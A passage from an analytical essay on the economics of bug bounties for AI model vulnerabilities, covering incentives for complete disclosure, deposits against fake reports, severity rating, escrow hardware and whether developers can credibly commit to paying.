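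A reporter who cares only about money gains *t* − *r* · *x*, which doesn't depend on severity, so two reporters with the same reserve price rank all offers identically. If an honest claim of "severe" brought one of them a larger gain than an honest claim of "mild" brought the other, the second would claim "severe" too. Honest reporters with the same reserve price must therefore have the same gain *U*(*r*), however severe their findings are. Since *U* falls at the rate *x* as the reserve price rises, they must also have the same chance of purchase, except perhaps at isolated prices where the buying curve jumps. Their payments must then be equal too.

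When the developer tries to reproduce each reported flaw, a reporter who has found only an ordinary jailbreak cannot get it accepted as a data leak. The payment can then depend on the severity the developer observes. The reporter can still make a flaw look milder than it is, for example by leaving out the step that makes it dangerous, but has no reason to if milder flaws earn less.

### The condition for complete disclosure

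Economists call something evidence if only certain people can produce it. A reporter who holds a set *S* of findings can show any part of *S* and nothing outside it. Write *P*(*T*) for the payment when the reporter shows the set *T*, and *r*ᵢ for the reserve price of finding *i*. Findings that the reporter keeps back retain their other uses, so the gain from showing *T* is

*P*(*T*) − (the sum of *r*ᵢ over the findings in *T*)

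Complete disclosure, which means reporting every finding one holds, is best for every possible reporter if and only if this gain never falls when the reporter adds a finding. In other words, for every set *S* and every finding *i* in it,

*P*(*S*) − *P*(*S* without *i*) ≥ *r*ᵢ

If the inequality failed for some set and some finding, a reporter who held exactly that set would do better by leaving that finding out. A reporter who plans to show only part of a set can add the missing findings one at a time without losing anything if the inequality always holds. When the payment also depends on what other people submit, complete disclosure is a dominant strategy if and only if the inequality holds for every possible set of other submissions.

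A capped reward can easily violate this condition. Suppose a developer pays $10,000 for one finding and $12,000 for two or three, and a reporter holds three findings with a reserve price of $3,000 each:

| Findings shown | Payment | Total reserve price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| 2 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 |

The reporter shows one finding and hides the other two because each is worth $3,000 elsewhere, while showing a second would add only $2,000 to the payment and showing a third would add nothing. A reporter with a reserve price of zero would lose nothing by showing all three, so a developer that tested this scheme on well-meaning volunteers might never notice the problem.

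The developer could get all three findings for the same $12,000 by paying $4,000 for each. The reporter would then gain $1,000 from reporting one finding, $2,000 from two and $3,000 from three. But people with a single finding and a reserve price between $4,000 and $10,000 would no longer sell. If the developer kept the first payment at $10,000, it would have to pay at least $13,000 for two findings and $16,000 for three.

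Paying only for a reporter's best finding has the same defect as a cap. Paying by average severity is worse. If a severe flaw alone earns $10,000 and a mild one alone earns $2,000, a reporter who discloses both receives the average, $6,000. Even a reporter willing to disclose the mild flaw for free would earn $4,000 more by hiding it.

A posted bounty of *b* dollars per finding, with no cap, meets the condition for every finding with a reserve price of up to *b*. The developer doesn't need to know the reserve prices or how many findings anyone has. Findings with higher reserve prices stay hidden only because the developer won't pay enough for them, since hiding them doesn't raise the price of the others.

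### Findings that substitute for one another

Adding up reserve prices makes sense only if selling one finding elsewhere doesn't change what the others are worth. Suppose a reporter holds three jailbreaks for the same model, and a broker will pay $9,000 for one that works but has no use for a second. Together, the three are worth $9,000 on the outside market. But after disclosing two, the reporter can still sell the third for $9,000, so disclosing the third must add at least $9,000 to the developer's payment.

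Someone who holds only two jailbreaks could do the same with the second, and someone who holds one could simply sell it. The developer sees only what people show, so it has to pay at least $9,000 for one jailbreak, $18,000 for two and $27,000 for three. It therefore pays $27,000 for a collection that would have earned $9,000 elsewhere, because a reporter can demonstrate three jailbreaks but can't prove that there is no fourth. A repair that blocks all the jailbreaks at once would avoid this expense if reporters expected it, because a withheld jailbreak would then be worthless.

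Findings that are valuable only together are easier to buy. If two flaws are worth $15,000 as a pair and nothing separately, paying $15,000 for the pair is enough to get both reported, as long as reporting one alone doesn't pay more.

### Can a dishonest rule do better?

By the revelation principle, a developer without access to evidence loses nothing by considering only rules under which people state their types honestly. With evidence, the usual argument for this can fail. *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) illustrates the problem with two types of person who want the same outcome, only one of whom has the proof that earns it. For example, a developer might pay $10,000 to anyone who demonstrates a data leak. If it only asked reporters whether they had found one, everyone would say yes. The principle holds again once the developer treats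 showing evidence as an action that some people can't take, and keeps that action in the rule.

It is simplest to apply when evidence is normal, meaning that each person can present everything they have at once. In *Hotelling Lectures*, Lipman (2023) states that with normal evidence, any outcome that some procedure can achieve is also achievable by one in which people simultaneously report their types honestly and present all their evidence. Showing the full set *S* proves that a reporter holds at least *S*, which covers everything that any smaller part of *S* could prove. Findings are therefore normal evidence unless the programme's rules prevent reporters from presenting them together, for example by accepting only one report a day.

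Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz show that randomness can help in such cases. If there is time for only one demonstration, the developer can ask the reporter for a list of findings and pick one at random for them to demonstrate. A reporter who includes invented findings then risks being asked to demonstrate one that doesn't exist.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont modelled evidence in 1986 by specifying which types each person can imitate. Their nested range condition requires that if one person can pass for a second and the second can pass for a third, then the first can pass for the third. The condition holds when people can hide findings but not invent them, because a part of a part of *S* is still a part of *S*.

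When reporters can exaggerate severity, a rule that relies on honest claims may not achieve everything that a rule allowing exaggeration can. Suppose a reporter can pass a flaw off as one class more severe than it is, but not two. If the developer pays $5,000 for any flaw presented as high severity, reporters with medium flaws will exaggerate and collect, while those with low-severity flaws can only reach medium and get nothing. The developer therefore pays for high and medium flaws but not low ones. No rule that relies on honest claims can do the same, because if the developer paid $5,000 for claims of "medium", reporters with low-severity flaws would make that claim too. A developer that wants this outcome might reasonably prefer a rule under which it expects some reporters to lie.

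Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, study a principal who chooses among actions based on several people's reports and evidence. They require honesty to be best for each person whatever the others claim and whatever evidence the others show, including combinations that no honest person would submit. This is stronger than requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy, yet in the class of problems they consider, the principal does just as well with it as without it.

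One of their problems is how to give a single prize to one of several people who all want it. Suppose a developer has one paid residency for a red-teamer. Each applicant's value to the developer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and half of the applicants have a portfolio that proves their exact value. The developer's best rule is to choose a favourite in advance and appoint that person unless someone else proves a value above a threshold, in which case the highest proven value wins. The threshold, about 41, is the average value of applicants who either have no portfolio or have one that proves a value below the threshold. Better evidence never hurts an applicant under this rule, so applicants don't have to guess what others will submit. The developer also doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance, because it always picks someone the developer would want to pick anyway.

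This result doesn't extend to buying findings from reporters whose reserve prices are private. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that a person's type can reverse their ranking of outcomes but can't otherwise change it. Reporters with different reserve prices violate this assumption because they trade money against findings at different rates.

### Lies about price that run in one direction

In the proof of Myerson's theorem, a reporter could name a price that was too high or too low, and ruling out both lies fixed the payment up to a constant. If only one of these lies is possible, the developer has much more freedom in choosing the payment.

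Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, study a producer who can overstate costs but not understate them. They prove that the buyer can then get honest cost reports under any buying rule, monotone or not, by paying low-cost producers enough to stop them from exaggerating. Under the ordinary assumptions, where producers can also understate costs, these payments might tempt high-cost producers to pose as low-cost ones.

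Revenue equivalence also fails, because the buying rule no longer determines the payments. It only sets a minimum for the difference in rent between a reporter with reserve price *r* and one with a higher reserve price *s*:

*U*(*r*) − *U*(*s*) ≥ ∫ᵣˢ *x̄*(*z*) d*z*

Here *x̄*(*z*) is the highest chance of purchase at any price from *z* to *s*. The curve *x̄* is called the monotone envelope of the buying rule, and it is the lowest curve that never rises with the price and never falls below the buying curve. When the rule is already monotone, the envelope equals the buying curve, and the minimum equals the rent in Myerson's formula.

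The earlier rule bought 30% of the time at $3,000 and 80% of the time at $8,000, and no payments could make reporting under it honest. If reporters can only overstate, and the chance of purchase is 30% at every price below $8,000, the envelope between the two prices is 80% throughout. The $3,000 reporter's rent must therefore exceed the $8,000 reporter's by at least $5,000 × 0.8 = $4,000. An average payment of $6,400 at $8,000 leaves the $8,000 reporter with no rent, and an average payment of $4,900 at $3,000 leaves the $3,000 reporter with $4,000. The $3,000 reporter would get the same $4,000 by naming $8,000, so honesty is as good as lying.

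The rule makes honest reporting optimal but is wasteful. The developer pays the cheaper reporter as much rent as if it bought from that reporter 80% of the time, yet it buys only 30% of the time. Buying 80% of the time would cost it another $1,500 on average to cover the reserve price but no extra rent, which is worthwhile if the finding is worth more than $3,000. Krähmer and Strausz show that whenever a purchase is worth the same to the buyer regardless of the producer's costs, the best rule is monotone and is the same as if both lies were possible.

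Their exception matters for vulnerabilities because expensive findings may be more serious. Suppose a finding with a reserve price of $3,000 is worth $2,000 to the developer, and one with a reserve price of $8,000 is worth $20,000. If reporters can overstate or understate their reserve prices, the developer can't buy only the expensive findings. It has to pay $8,000 for every finding, and loses $6,000 on each cheap one. If reporters can only overstate, the developer can pay those with cheap findings $5,000 to admit this and keep their findings, which loses $1,000 less.

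Yoon (2026), in *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions*, extends the comparison to several competitors. In Yoon's single-object auction, bidders can understate their values but not overstate them. Yoon uses linear programming to prove that the seller's highest possible average revenue is the same as when bidders can lie in both directions. Honesty is an equilibrium in this auction but need not be a dominant strategy. The proof covers independent bidders with finitely many possible values, and Yoon leaves continuous values for later work.

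The result also applies to a developer that wants to buy one finding, which is worth *V* to it whoever supplies it. If no reserve price *r* is above *V*, then *V* − *r* corresponds to the bidder's value and the developer's profit to the seller's revenue. Overstating a reserve price is equivalent to understating a value, and everyone's gains stay the same. Preventing red-teamers from understating their prices would therefore gain the developer nothing on average, because overstatement is the lie that costs it money.

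Nothing stops a reporter from naming a price that is too low. A restriction on naming one that is too high is easier to imagine and much more useful. Suppose the developer pays more than a base amount only to reporters who can document a rival offer. A reporter can hide an offer but can't show one that nobody made. The developer could then match each documented offer, and reporters would be honest without earning any rent. Krähmer and Strausz note that in standard cases a buyer who has to prevent only understatement can do as well as one who knows the costs. In practice, though, a friend could write a false offer, and the policy would encourage red-teamers to approach brokers.

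### Private prices and hidden findings together

Red-teamers can misreport the number of findings in only one direction, by hiding some of them. The closest existing models concern suppliers whose unit cost and capacity are both private. Iyengar and Kumar (2008), in *Optimal procurement mechanisms for divisible goods with capacitated suppliers*, and Malakhov and Vohra both study suppliers who can understate their capacity but not overstate it. Malakhov and Vohra justify this restriction by the heavy penalties suppliers would face for failing to deliver. A developer that reproduces each finding needs no such penalty, because an invented finding would fail to reproduce.

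A supplier can profit from hiding capacity even when it names an honest price. Ray, Mandal and Narahari (2015), in *Profit Maximizing Prior-free Multi-unit Procurement Auctions with Capacitated Sellers*, give an example in which the buyer pays every winner the price of the first supplier it rejects. One supplier raises its profit from 200 to 360 by offering 90 units instead of 100. The buyer then gets the missing ten units from the supplier it would have rejected first, so the next, more expensive supplier sets the price for every winner.

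The same thing can happen with a handful of findings. Suppose a developer wants four distinct jailbreaks, which it values equally, and four reporters have these to sell:

| Reporter | Findings held | Reserve price of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | $3,000 |
| B | 2 | $4,000 |
| C | 1 | $5,000 |
| D | 1 | $9,000 |

If everyone is honest, the developer buys from A and B at C's price of $5,000, and B gains $2,000. If B hides one finding, the developer also buys from C and pays D's price of $9,000 for each of the four purchases. B then gains $5,000 from a single sale and keeps the other finding.

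To prevent this, let *x*(*p*, *m*) be the number of findings that the developer buys from a reporter who names a price *p* for each and shows *m* of them. The payment formula becomes

*t*(*p*, *m*) = *p* · *x*(*p*, *m*) + ∫ₚᴴ *x*(*z*, *m*) d*z*

with zero rent at the highest price *H*. Naming the true price and showing every finding is a dominant strategy if, whatever the other reporters do,

1. the number bought never rises with the named price, and
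2. the number bought never falls when the reporter shows more findings.

Consider a reporter who holds *n* findings with a reserve price of *r* each, and who names a price *p* and shows *m* findings, where *m* is at most *n*. For a fixed *m*, Myerson's theorem applies, with the number of findings bought in place of the probability of purchase. Changing the named price from *p* to *r* therefore never reduces the reporter's gain, which at the honest price is ∫ᵣᴴ *x*(*z*, *m*) d*z*. If the reporter then shows all *n* findings, the developer buys at least as many as before at every price *z*, so the integral can't shrink. Complete honesty is therefore at least as good as any combination of a false price and hidden findings.

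Gujar and Narahari (2009) use the same two steps in *An Optimal Multi-Unit Combinatorial Procurement Auction with Single Minded Bidders* to prove a version in which honesty is an equilibrium. Ray and colleagues state Iyengar and Kumar's exact condition for dominant strategies, which is slightly weaker than condition 2. This exact condition requires only that the rent never fall as the supplier shows more capacity, so the number bought can fall at some prices if it rises enough at higher ones.

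Under this formula, the developer still buys two findings each from A and B. If B shows both, B sells two at any price below $5,000 and one at any price between $5,000 and $9,000, so the developer pays B $5,000 + $9,000 = $14,000, and B gains $6,000. If B showed only one, it would receive $9,000 and gain $5,000, so it now prefers to show both. A also receives $14,000, which brings the developer's total to $28,000. Under the simpler rule, the developer would have paid $20,000 if nobody had hidden anything and $36,000 once B hid a finding.

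### Good reasons to pay less that backfire

A developer might use the number of findings a reporter submits to guess how much they would accept for each. Someone who submits many jailbreaks may have an automated tool that produces them cheaply, and so may accept less per finding. Suppose the developer values each finding at $12,000. It believes that reserve prices per finding are spread evenly between $4,000 and $10,000 for people with one finding, and between zero and $4,000 for people with three. If reporters couldn't hide findings, the developer's best offers would be $8,000 for a single finding and $4,000 each for three.

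But a reporter with three findings and a reserve price of $3,000 would gain $3,000 by showing them all and $5,000 by showing one. Anyone with three findings and a reserve price above $2,000 would hide two of them. Gujar and Narahari exclude this case by assuming that a supplier's virtual cost never rises with its capacity. The developer can use what it knows about prolific reporters only if the rent still doesn't fall as a reporter discloses more findings.

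Diminishing returns create a similar temptation, since a tenth jailbreak may teach the developer less than the first. Ray and colleagues design an auction for a buyer with no prior knowledge of costs. It randomly splits the sellers into two groups, calculates the highest profit a single price could have earned from one group, and uses that as the profit target for the other. The sellers who qualify split what remains equally per unit. Ray and colleagues prove that sellers will report their capacity honestly if every unit is worth the same to the buyer, but the proof doesn't extend to units of diminishing value.

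For example, suppose the first four findings are worth $12,000 each to the developer, a fifth adds nothing, and the developer's target profit is $10,000. The developer can pay $9,500 each for four findings but only $7,600 each for five. A reporter who has two of the five and a reserve price of $7,000 each would gain $1,200 by showing both and $2,500 by showing only one.

Under Singer's rule for dividing a fixed pot, a reporter with more than one finding can also gain by hiding one. In the earlier example with a $60,000 pot, the three cheapest findings sold for $18,000 each. Suppose one person holds both the $12,000 and the $18,000 findings. If this reporter submits both, the first sells for $18,000, a gain of $6,000. The second doesn't sell, but its price determines the payment for the first. If the reporter leaves out the second, the next price is $25,000, so the payment rises to the equal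 share of $20,000 and the gain rises to $8,000. Submitting the second finding at an inflated price would have the same result. To prevent this, the developer would have to calculate each person's payment without using that person's other findings, and would then need another way to stay within the pot.

This reporter's two findings have different reserve prices. The capacity models don't allow this because they describe a supplier by one cost and one quantity. A flat bounty for each finding avoids this problem because the reporter can decide separately whether to disclose each one.

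The comparison with suppliers has a more serious weakness. A factory that offers 100 units and sells 60 still has the other 40, but a reporter who shows the developer a jailbreak has usually given it away, because the developer can repair the flaw without buying the report. In the four-jailbreak example, C and D would have to reveal their findings without being paid. They would be better off not taking part, and without them the developer couldn't calculate what to pay A and B. The rule works only if reporters can prove what they hold before handing it over, perhaps by showing the harmful output without the prompt that produced it, or by giving the finding to a third party both sides trust. Otherwise the developer has to pay at least the reserve price for every valid finding it asks to see.

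## Checking reports, rating severity and keeping the promise to pay

Complete disclosure depends on the developer telling real findings from invented ones. Reviewers sometimes get this wrong, and with language models, invented reports now take almost no effort to write. A developer can check reports more carefully, charge people for the ones it rejects, or both.

### How large a deposit has to be

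Let *e* be the probability that a reviewer accepts a false report, *P* the payment for an accepted report, and *k* the cost of writing it. The author also puts down a deposit *D* and loses it if the reviewer rejects the report. On average, an invented report then brings its author

*eP* − *k* − (1 − *e*)*D*

Inventing a report does not pay when this amount is zero or less, so the deposit must satisfy

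*D* ≥ (*eP* − *k*)/(1 − *e*)

For a payment of $30,000, an error rate of 1% and a writing cost of $1, the deposit has to be about $302 to make false reports unprofitable. Without a deposit, the reviewer would have to let through no more than one false report in 30,000. When a convincing fake took a day's work, that work probably cost more than the $300 the fake would earn on average, so no deposit was needed.

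Actual deposits can be smaller. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* uses $10 and $100 as examples. With the same error rate and writing cost, a $100 deposit is enough for payments of up to $10,000, and a $10 deposit for payments of up to about $1,090. Cantina keeps the deposit if a report is spam or exaggerates its severity, but returns it after an honest mistake. Returning it is fairer to honest reporters, but if half of the rejected fakes are judged to be honest mistakes, the $302 deposit has to double.

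The Ethereum Foundation, which pays for reports of flaws in the software behind the Ethereum blockchain, instead charges a small nonrefundable fee. A fee of $299 would be enough in the example, but honest reporters would have to pay it with every report.

A refundable deposit costs honest reporters money only when reviewers wrongly reject valid reports. If that happens 5% of the time, a $302 deposit costs them an average of $15, compared with $1,500 in missed payments. The deposit matters more to someone with a minor finding who isn't sure it will count. For a $500 bounty, a $302 deposit would put off anyone with less than a 38% chance of acceptance, even if they had no other use for the finding. But a $500 bounty needs a deposit of only about $4, so the developer can scale the deposit to the maximum bounty for a report.

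A small deposit mainly deters people who know their reports are false. Many people believe ChatGPT will find a security flaw if they ask for one, according to a talk covered in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). Someone who thinks such a report has an even chance of being real would still submit it for a $30,000 payment unless the deposit were also about $30,000.

### Reading reports and running them

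The required deposit rises quickly with the error rate. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, tested whether language models could recognise invalid reports from the bounty platform HackerOne. GPT-5, given only the text, accepted about 72% of them. At that rate, a $30,000 payment would require a deposit of about $77,000. The test probably exaggerates the danger, since its invalid reports include accurate ones that needed no security action. For one category of flaw, showing the model similar past reports, with reasons for any rejections, cut its acceptance of invalid reports from 71% to 14%. The same payment would then still require a deposit of nearly $4,900.

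Running the attack is a better check. In May 2025, the open-source project curl received a report with a demonstration and output from a debugging session, but Brockmeier recounts that the session was fake and the function named in the report didn't exist. The Ethereum Foundation discards reports without a reproducible demonstration, and for most flaws it wants one that runs on a local test network or as a reproducible test of the software's state. In *Raising the bar*, the software-hosting company GitHub also asks for a working demonstration of real harm, and it welcomes AI-assisted reports that people have checked.

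Demanding proof can also exclude real findings. Oyama and colleagues cite a case in which reviewers closed reports of leaked private keys without payment because the reporters hadn't shown that the keys could be exploited. Showing this would have required an actual attack.

### From false reports to too many real ones

The curl project's bug bounty started in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of submissions used to be genuine, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. In July of that year, curl's founder, Stenberg (2025), classed about 20% of submissions as "AI slop", so most of the worthless reports were not obviously machine-written.

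Reports fell off after curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026, but the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It moved back in March, still without rewards. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them were real vulnerabilities. Nearly all the reporters had used AI. The end of the bounty is hard to credit for this improvement because AI tools were getting better at the same time. Money alone can't explain the earlier flood of reports either, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable rise.

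Deposits don't prevent a flood of valid reports, because the people who submit them get their money back. Reviewers then run short of time. The curl maintainers were soon receiving more than one report a day, and for all of July 2026 they accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support.

GitHub responded by splitting its bounty in two. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) sets these payments for reports made from 27 July:

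| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers qualify for the higher rates with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers to the public programme can submit up to four reports before they need a good enough record on HackerOne.

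The lower public rates make fake reports less attractive. With a top payment of $10,000, a deposit of $100 would be enough, rather than $302. GitHub relies on the submission limit instead of a deposit. Four fakes, each with a 1% chance of acceptance, would earn $396 on average. The limit works only if new accounts are hard to get, and Stenberg found that people he had banned from reporting to curl could return under a new account the next day.

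The gap between the two programmes also gives newcomers a reason to hold back their best findings. A newcomer with two high findings and a critical one would earn $20,000 by submitting all three at once. If GitHub pays according to the reporter's status at the time of each submission, the same person could earn $40,000 by submitting the two high findings first to qualify, and then the critical one.

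### What anti-spam rules cost the developer

Deposits, submission limits and demands for proof all make reporting more burdensome. Oyama and colleagues model how this affects the developer. They start from the *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* model of the race for severe flaws, then add the burden on each researcher of taking part and the burden on the developer of processing reports. Researchers join until the expected gain only just covers their burden. Attackers never submit reports, so the burden of reporting doesn't affect them.

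In the main example, a heavier burden cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If processing reports is free, the developer's total cost rises by 9%, because attackers reach more of the flaws first. If processing isn't free, the developer also saves money by receiving fewer reports. These savings outweigh the extra damage once processing costs more than 0.211 per unit of search effort, in the model's units. At 0.4, the heavier burden reduces the developer's total cost by 6%.

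The break-even point rises with the developer's loss from a successful attack, from 0.118 when the loss is 10 to 0.849 when it is 100. These results assume that the bounty stays fixed. In the main example, a developer that can adjust its bounty never gains from the heavier burden, because it could reduce the number of researchers by paying less.

When researchers leave, a platform might not notice that the developer has become less safe, because success per researcher improves. With fewer rivals, each remaining researcher's chance of being first to find a severe flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

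The model's largest omission is false reports. Anti-spam rules exist to stop them, so the model understates the benefit of those rules. Its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates from data. If attackers and researchers mostly look for different flaws, losing researchers does less harm than the model predicts.

One of its results is easier to apply. A rule has helped if the savings on processing and bounties exceed the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the fall in the number of valid severe reports. If an attack costs $200,000 and the developer receives three fewer such reports a year, annual savings of more than $600,000 show that the rule helped. Smaller savings don't show whether it helped, since attackers might never have found those three flaws.

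Oyama and colleagues conclude that a filter that removes only worthless reports is better than a burden on everyone. A refundable deposit is fairly close to such a filter as long as reviewers rarely reject valid reports.

### Paying for verified severity

When curl paid up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, "every report is labeled critical", as Stenberg put it in the talk. If payment depends on verified severity, the reporter's label doesn't affect it. But reviewers also misjudge severity, and their mistakes change what a finding is worth to the reporter.

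GitHub's public rates pay $5,000 for a high-severity finding. If reviewers rate such findings as medium 20% of the time and critical 5% of the time, the average payment is $4,650. A reporter with a reserve price of $4,800 would then withhold the finding, even though the posted bounty is higher. A reporter with the same reserve price who dislikes risk would need an average payment above $4,800.

Mistakes do more harm when reporters can influence them. If a dramatic write-up makes a medium finding ten percentage points more likely to pass as high, it raises the expected payment by $300 at GitHub's public rates and $1,250 at the invitation-only rates. Replacing *P* in the deposit formula with the difference between the two payments gives a penalty for exaggeration. A low finding with a 5% chance of passing as high would require a penalty of $250 at the public rates. But the same penalty would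 also punish reporters who sincerely disagree with the reviewer.

Reviewers may also favour people they trust. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of closely similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation had the better outcome in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%, and the rest were ties. In one pair, a well-known researcher's report of a flaw on one company's site succeeded, while a near-unknown got nothing for reporting the same type of flaw on another company's site. The flaw may have mattered more on the first site, so such comparisons are only suggestive. If the bias is real, newcomers need a higher posted bounty than established researchers to disclose the same finding.

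Reputation scores can discourage disclosure too. HackerOne adds seven points for a valid report and takes away five for one that its reviewers mark "not applicable". If those are the only two possible outcomes, a report with less than a 42% chance of acceptance lowers the reporter's score on average. A reporter who needs a good score to keep submitting may therefore withhold a doubtful finding that they would otherwise have reported without payment.

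### Flaws that appear only some of the time

Piao and colleagues note that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to classify and report. Suppose a prompt gets past a safeguard once in 50 attempts. A reviewer who tries it ten times has an 18% chance of seeing it work, and one who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance. If the bounty is $5,000 and the reporter loses a $302 deposit when the reviewer can't reproduce the flaw, the reporter can expect about $670 with ten tries and $4,300 with 100. An honest reporter may therefore not report a real flaw if the reviewer won't test it enough.

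More attempts also help people who exaggerate if one success is enough for full payment. A bad output that appears once in 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100, so the person who reported it would have the same chance of being paid in full. The developer can avoid this by paying in proportion to the success rate it measures. A flaw that works 2% of the time then earns 2% of the full amount on average, however many attempts the reviewer makes, though the payment varies less with more attempts.

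The reviewer has to run new attempts rather than rely on the reporter's own. If a prompt works 10% of the time, a reporter who runs 20 batches of ten attempts has a 77% chance of getting at least one batch with three or more successes, and can submit that batch alone. Every output in it is real, but the flaw looks at least three times as reliable as it is. Hiding failed attempts therefore makes a finding look more serious, which breaks an assumption behind complete disclosure, that hiding evidence normally makes findings look less serious.

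### Showing a finding gives it away

In Myerson's model, a seller who doesn't sell still has the item, but a reporter who has shown the developer a jailbreak has usually given it away. If the reporter gives up the finding only when the developer buys it, the gain from naming price *p* is *t*(*p*) − *r* · *x*(*p*), where *r* is the reporter's reserve price. If the reporter has to reveal the finding first, the gain is *t*(*p*) − *r*. The reserve price then doesn't affect which price is best to name, so every reporter will name whichever price brings the largest payment. Honesty can be dominant only if the payment is the same at every price, as with a posted bounty.

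Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow described the general problem around 1960. Inventors have to reveal an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose a form of escrow that uses a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to keep a program's data secret even from the machine's owner. Inside it, the seller's AI agent shows the invention to the buyer's AI agent, and the two bargain. If they agree, the buyer gets the invention and the seller gets the money, and if they don't, the hardware deletes everything.

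In their model, the agents split the gain from trade equally, so a finding worth $12,000 to the developer and $4,000 elsewhere would sell for $8,000. To make honest pricing a dominant strategy, the same hardware could instead pay the developer's secret ceiling for any working finding whose asking price is at or below that ceiling, and release only those findings to the developer.

Such hardware is not perfectly secure. Stephenson and colleagues therefore compare what its operator could gain by stealing a secret with the penalty for being caught. An operator who faces a 20% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty has no reason to steal anything worth less than $250,000.

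AI findings are harder to check because the program has to run the model to test them. If it sends the prompt to the developer's ordinary servers, the developer can read it. To prevent this, the developer would have to put a copy of the model inside the secure hardware or give one to a neutral assessor. Using an assessor is simpler, but both sides have to trust it. Even the assessor's certificate can reveal something, since a developer who learns that an e-mail agent has a working data leak knows where to look.

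In principle, a reporter could replace the assessor with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement while revealing nothing else. The reporter would prove that some hidden prompt makes the model produce a particular output. But the proof would have to cover the model's entire computation, which would take a lot of computing power for a large model. Showing the output alone proves little, because the reporter could have written it or taken it from another model.

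### The developer's incentive to underrate

Even when a developer posts its bounty rates in advance, reporters hand over a finding before the developer decides what it is worth. At GitHub's invitation-only rates, the company would save $12,500 by rating a high-severity finding as medium.

Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, study auctioneers who deal with each bidder privately and may break their own rules as long as what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. They call a mechanism credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in this way.

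Threshold payments can fail this test. Suppose a developer wants to buy one of two findings, and the reporters ask $4,000 and $5,000. The cheaper reporter should receive $5,000, but the developer can save $900 by claiming that the rival asked $4,100, and the winner can't tell the difference. Singer's rule for dividing a fixed pot has the same weakness, because its payments can also depend on other people's prices.

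Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction can use a single round of sealed bids, make honesty a dominant strategy and be credible all at once. Their main result assumes that bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution, and that only the winner pays. A sealed auction in which winners pay their own bids is credible, but it gives bidders a reason to bid below their values. An auction with rising prices is credible and makes it dominant for bidders to stay in until the price reaches their value, but it takes several rounds.

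The equivalent for a developer buying findings is a falling price. In the earlier example, the best bounty for a $12,000 finding was $6,000, and all reserve prices up to $10,000 were equally likely. The developer starts at $6,000 and lowers the price until only one reporter remains. If the rival leaves at $5,000, the developer can buy at that price for a profit of $7,000. It could pretend that the rival was still there and go down to $4,000, but the remaining reporter would stay only 80% of the time, so the average profit would fall to $6,400 and the developer has no reason to cheat.

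With a posted bounty, the developer has no rival prices to misstate, but it can still misstate severity. Akbarpour and Li don't model disputes about quality, but their test still applies. The developer can safely underrate a finding whenever the reporter would find the lower rating plausible. It can also falsely claim that its reviewers couldn't reproduce the flaw or that someone else reported it first.

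A published reward table reduces this freedom only if it is specific. Wang and colleagues explain that Google's tables list maximum rewards and that its own reviewers set the final amount after considering factors such as exploitability and the quality of the report. Many amounts below the maximum would therefore seem plausible to the reporter. GitHub has replaced its ranges with a single amount for each severity class, but can still add bonuses. It can no longer pay less within a class, although a borderline decision between two classes now matters more.

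Publishing the ratings lets outsiders check them. Since October 2026, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can object to a rating. The change was mainly meant to share the work, and Stenberg admits that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws. An AI developer could publish its ratings after fixing the flaws, but a published jailbreak might still work on other companies' models.

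Outside arbitration is another remedy. Cantina's *Bug Bounty* guide includes a standard severity scale and mediation for disputes. But the companies that run bounties pay the platforms, which gives a platform some reason to side with them. In a more independent example, a reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, after the curl project refused to list a flaw as a vulnerability. MITRE contacted curl in February 2026, asked for its reasons three times, and agreed with the project in June. The dispute didn't involve money, but a similar four-month delay would be long for a reporter waiting for a bounty.

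Charging the loser would discourage weak appeals. With a $1,000 fee and GitHub's invitation-only rates, a reporter who believes a medium finding should be high would appeal if the chance of winning were above 7%. For a dispute between low and medium at the public rates, the chance would have to exceed 36%, so the fee would also deter many reasonable appeals over small sums.

A developer's concern for its reputation can keep it honest without an arbitrator, but only if cheating is likely enough to be discovered and costly enough when it is. If underrating a finding saves $12,500 and has a 5% chance of being discovered, honesty is the more profitable choice only if discovery would cost the developer at least $250,000 in lost reports and goodwill. A loss that large is plausible for a large company with a permanent programme, but less so for a start-up or a one-time contest.

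A more direct solution is to separate rating flaws from paying for them. Stenberg acknowledges that an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid curl's rewards for years, so the maintainers who rated the flaws saved no money by rating them low. A company could do something similar by paying its bounty budget into an outside fund and giving up any claim to what is left over.

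## Delayed reports and findings that develop in stages

A reporter may withhold a finding until the price rises or until more work makes the finding more valuable. The flaw stays unfixed in the meantime. Neither Myerson's theorem nor the condition for complete disclosure covers this choice of timing.

### Waiting with a finished finding

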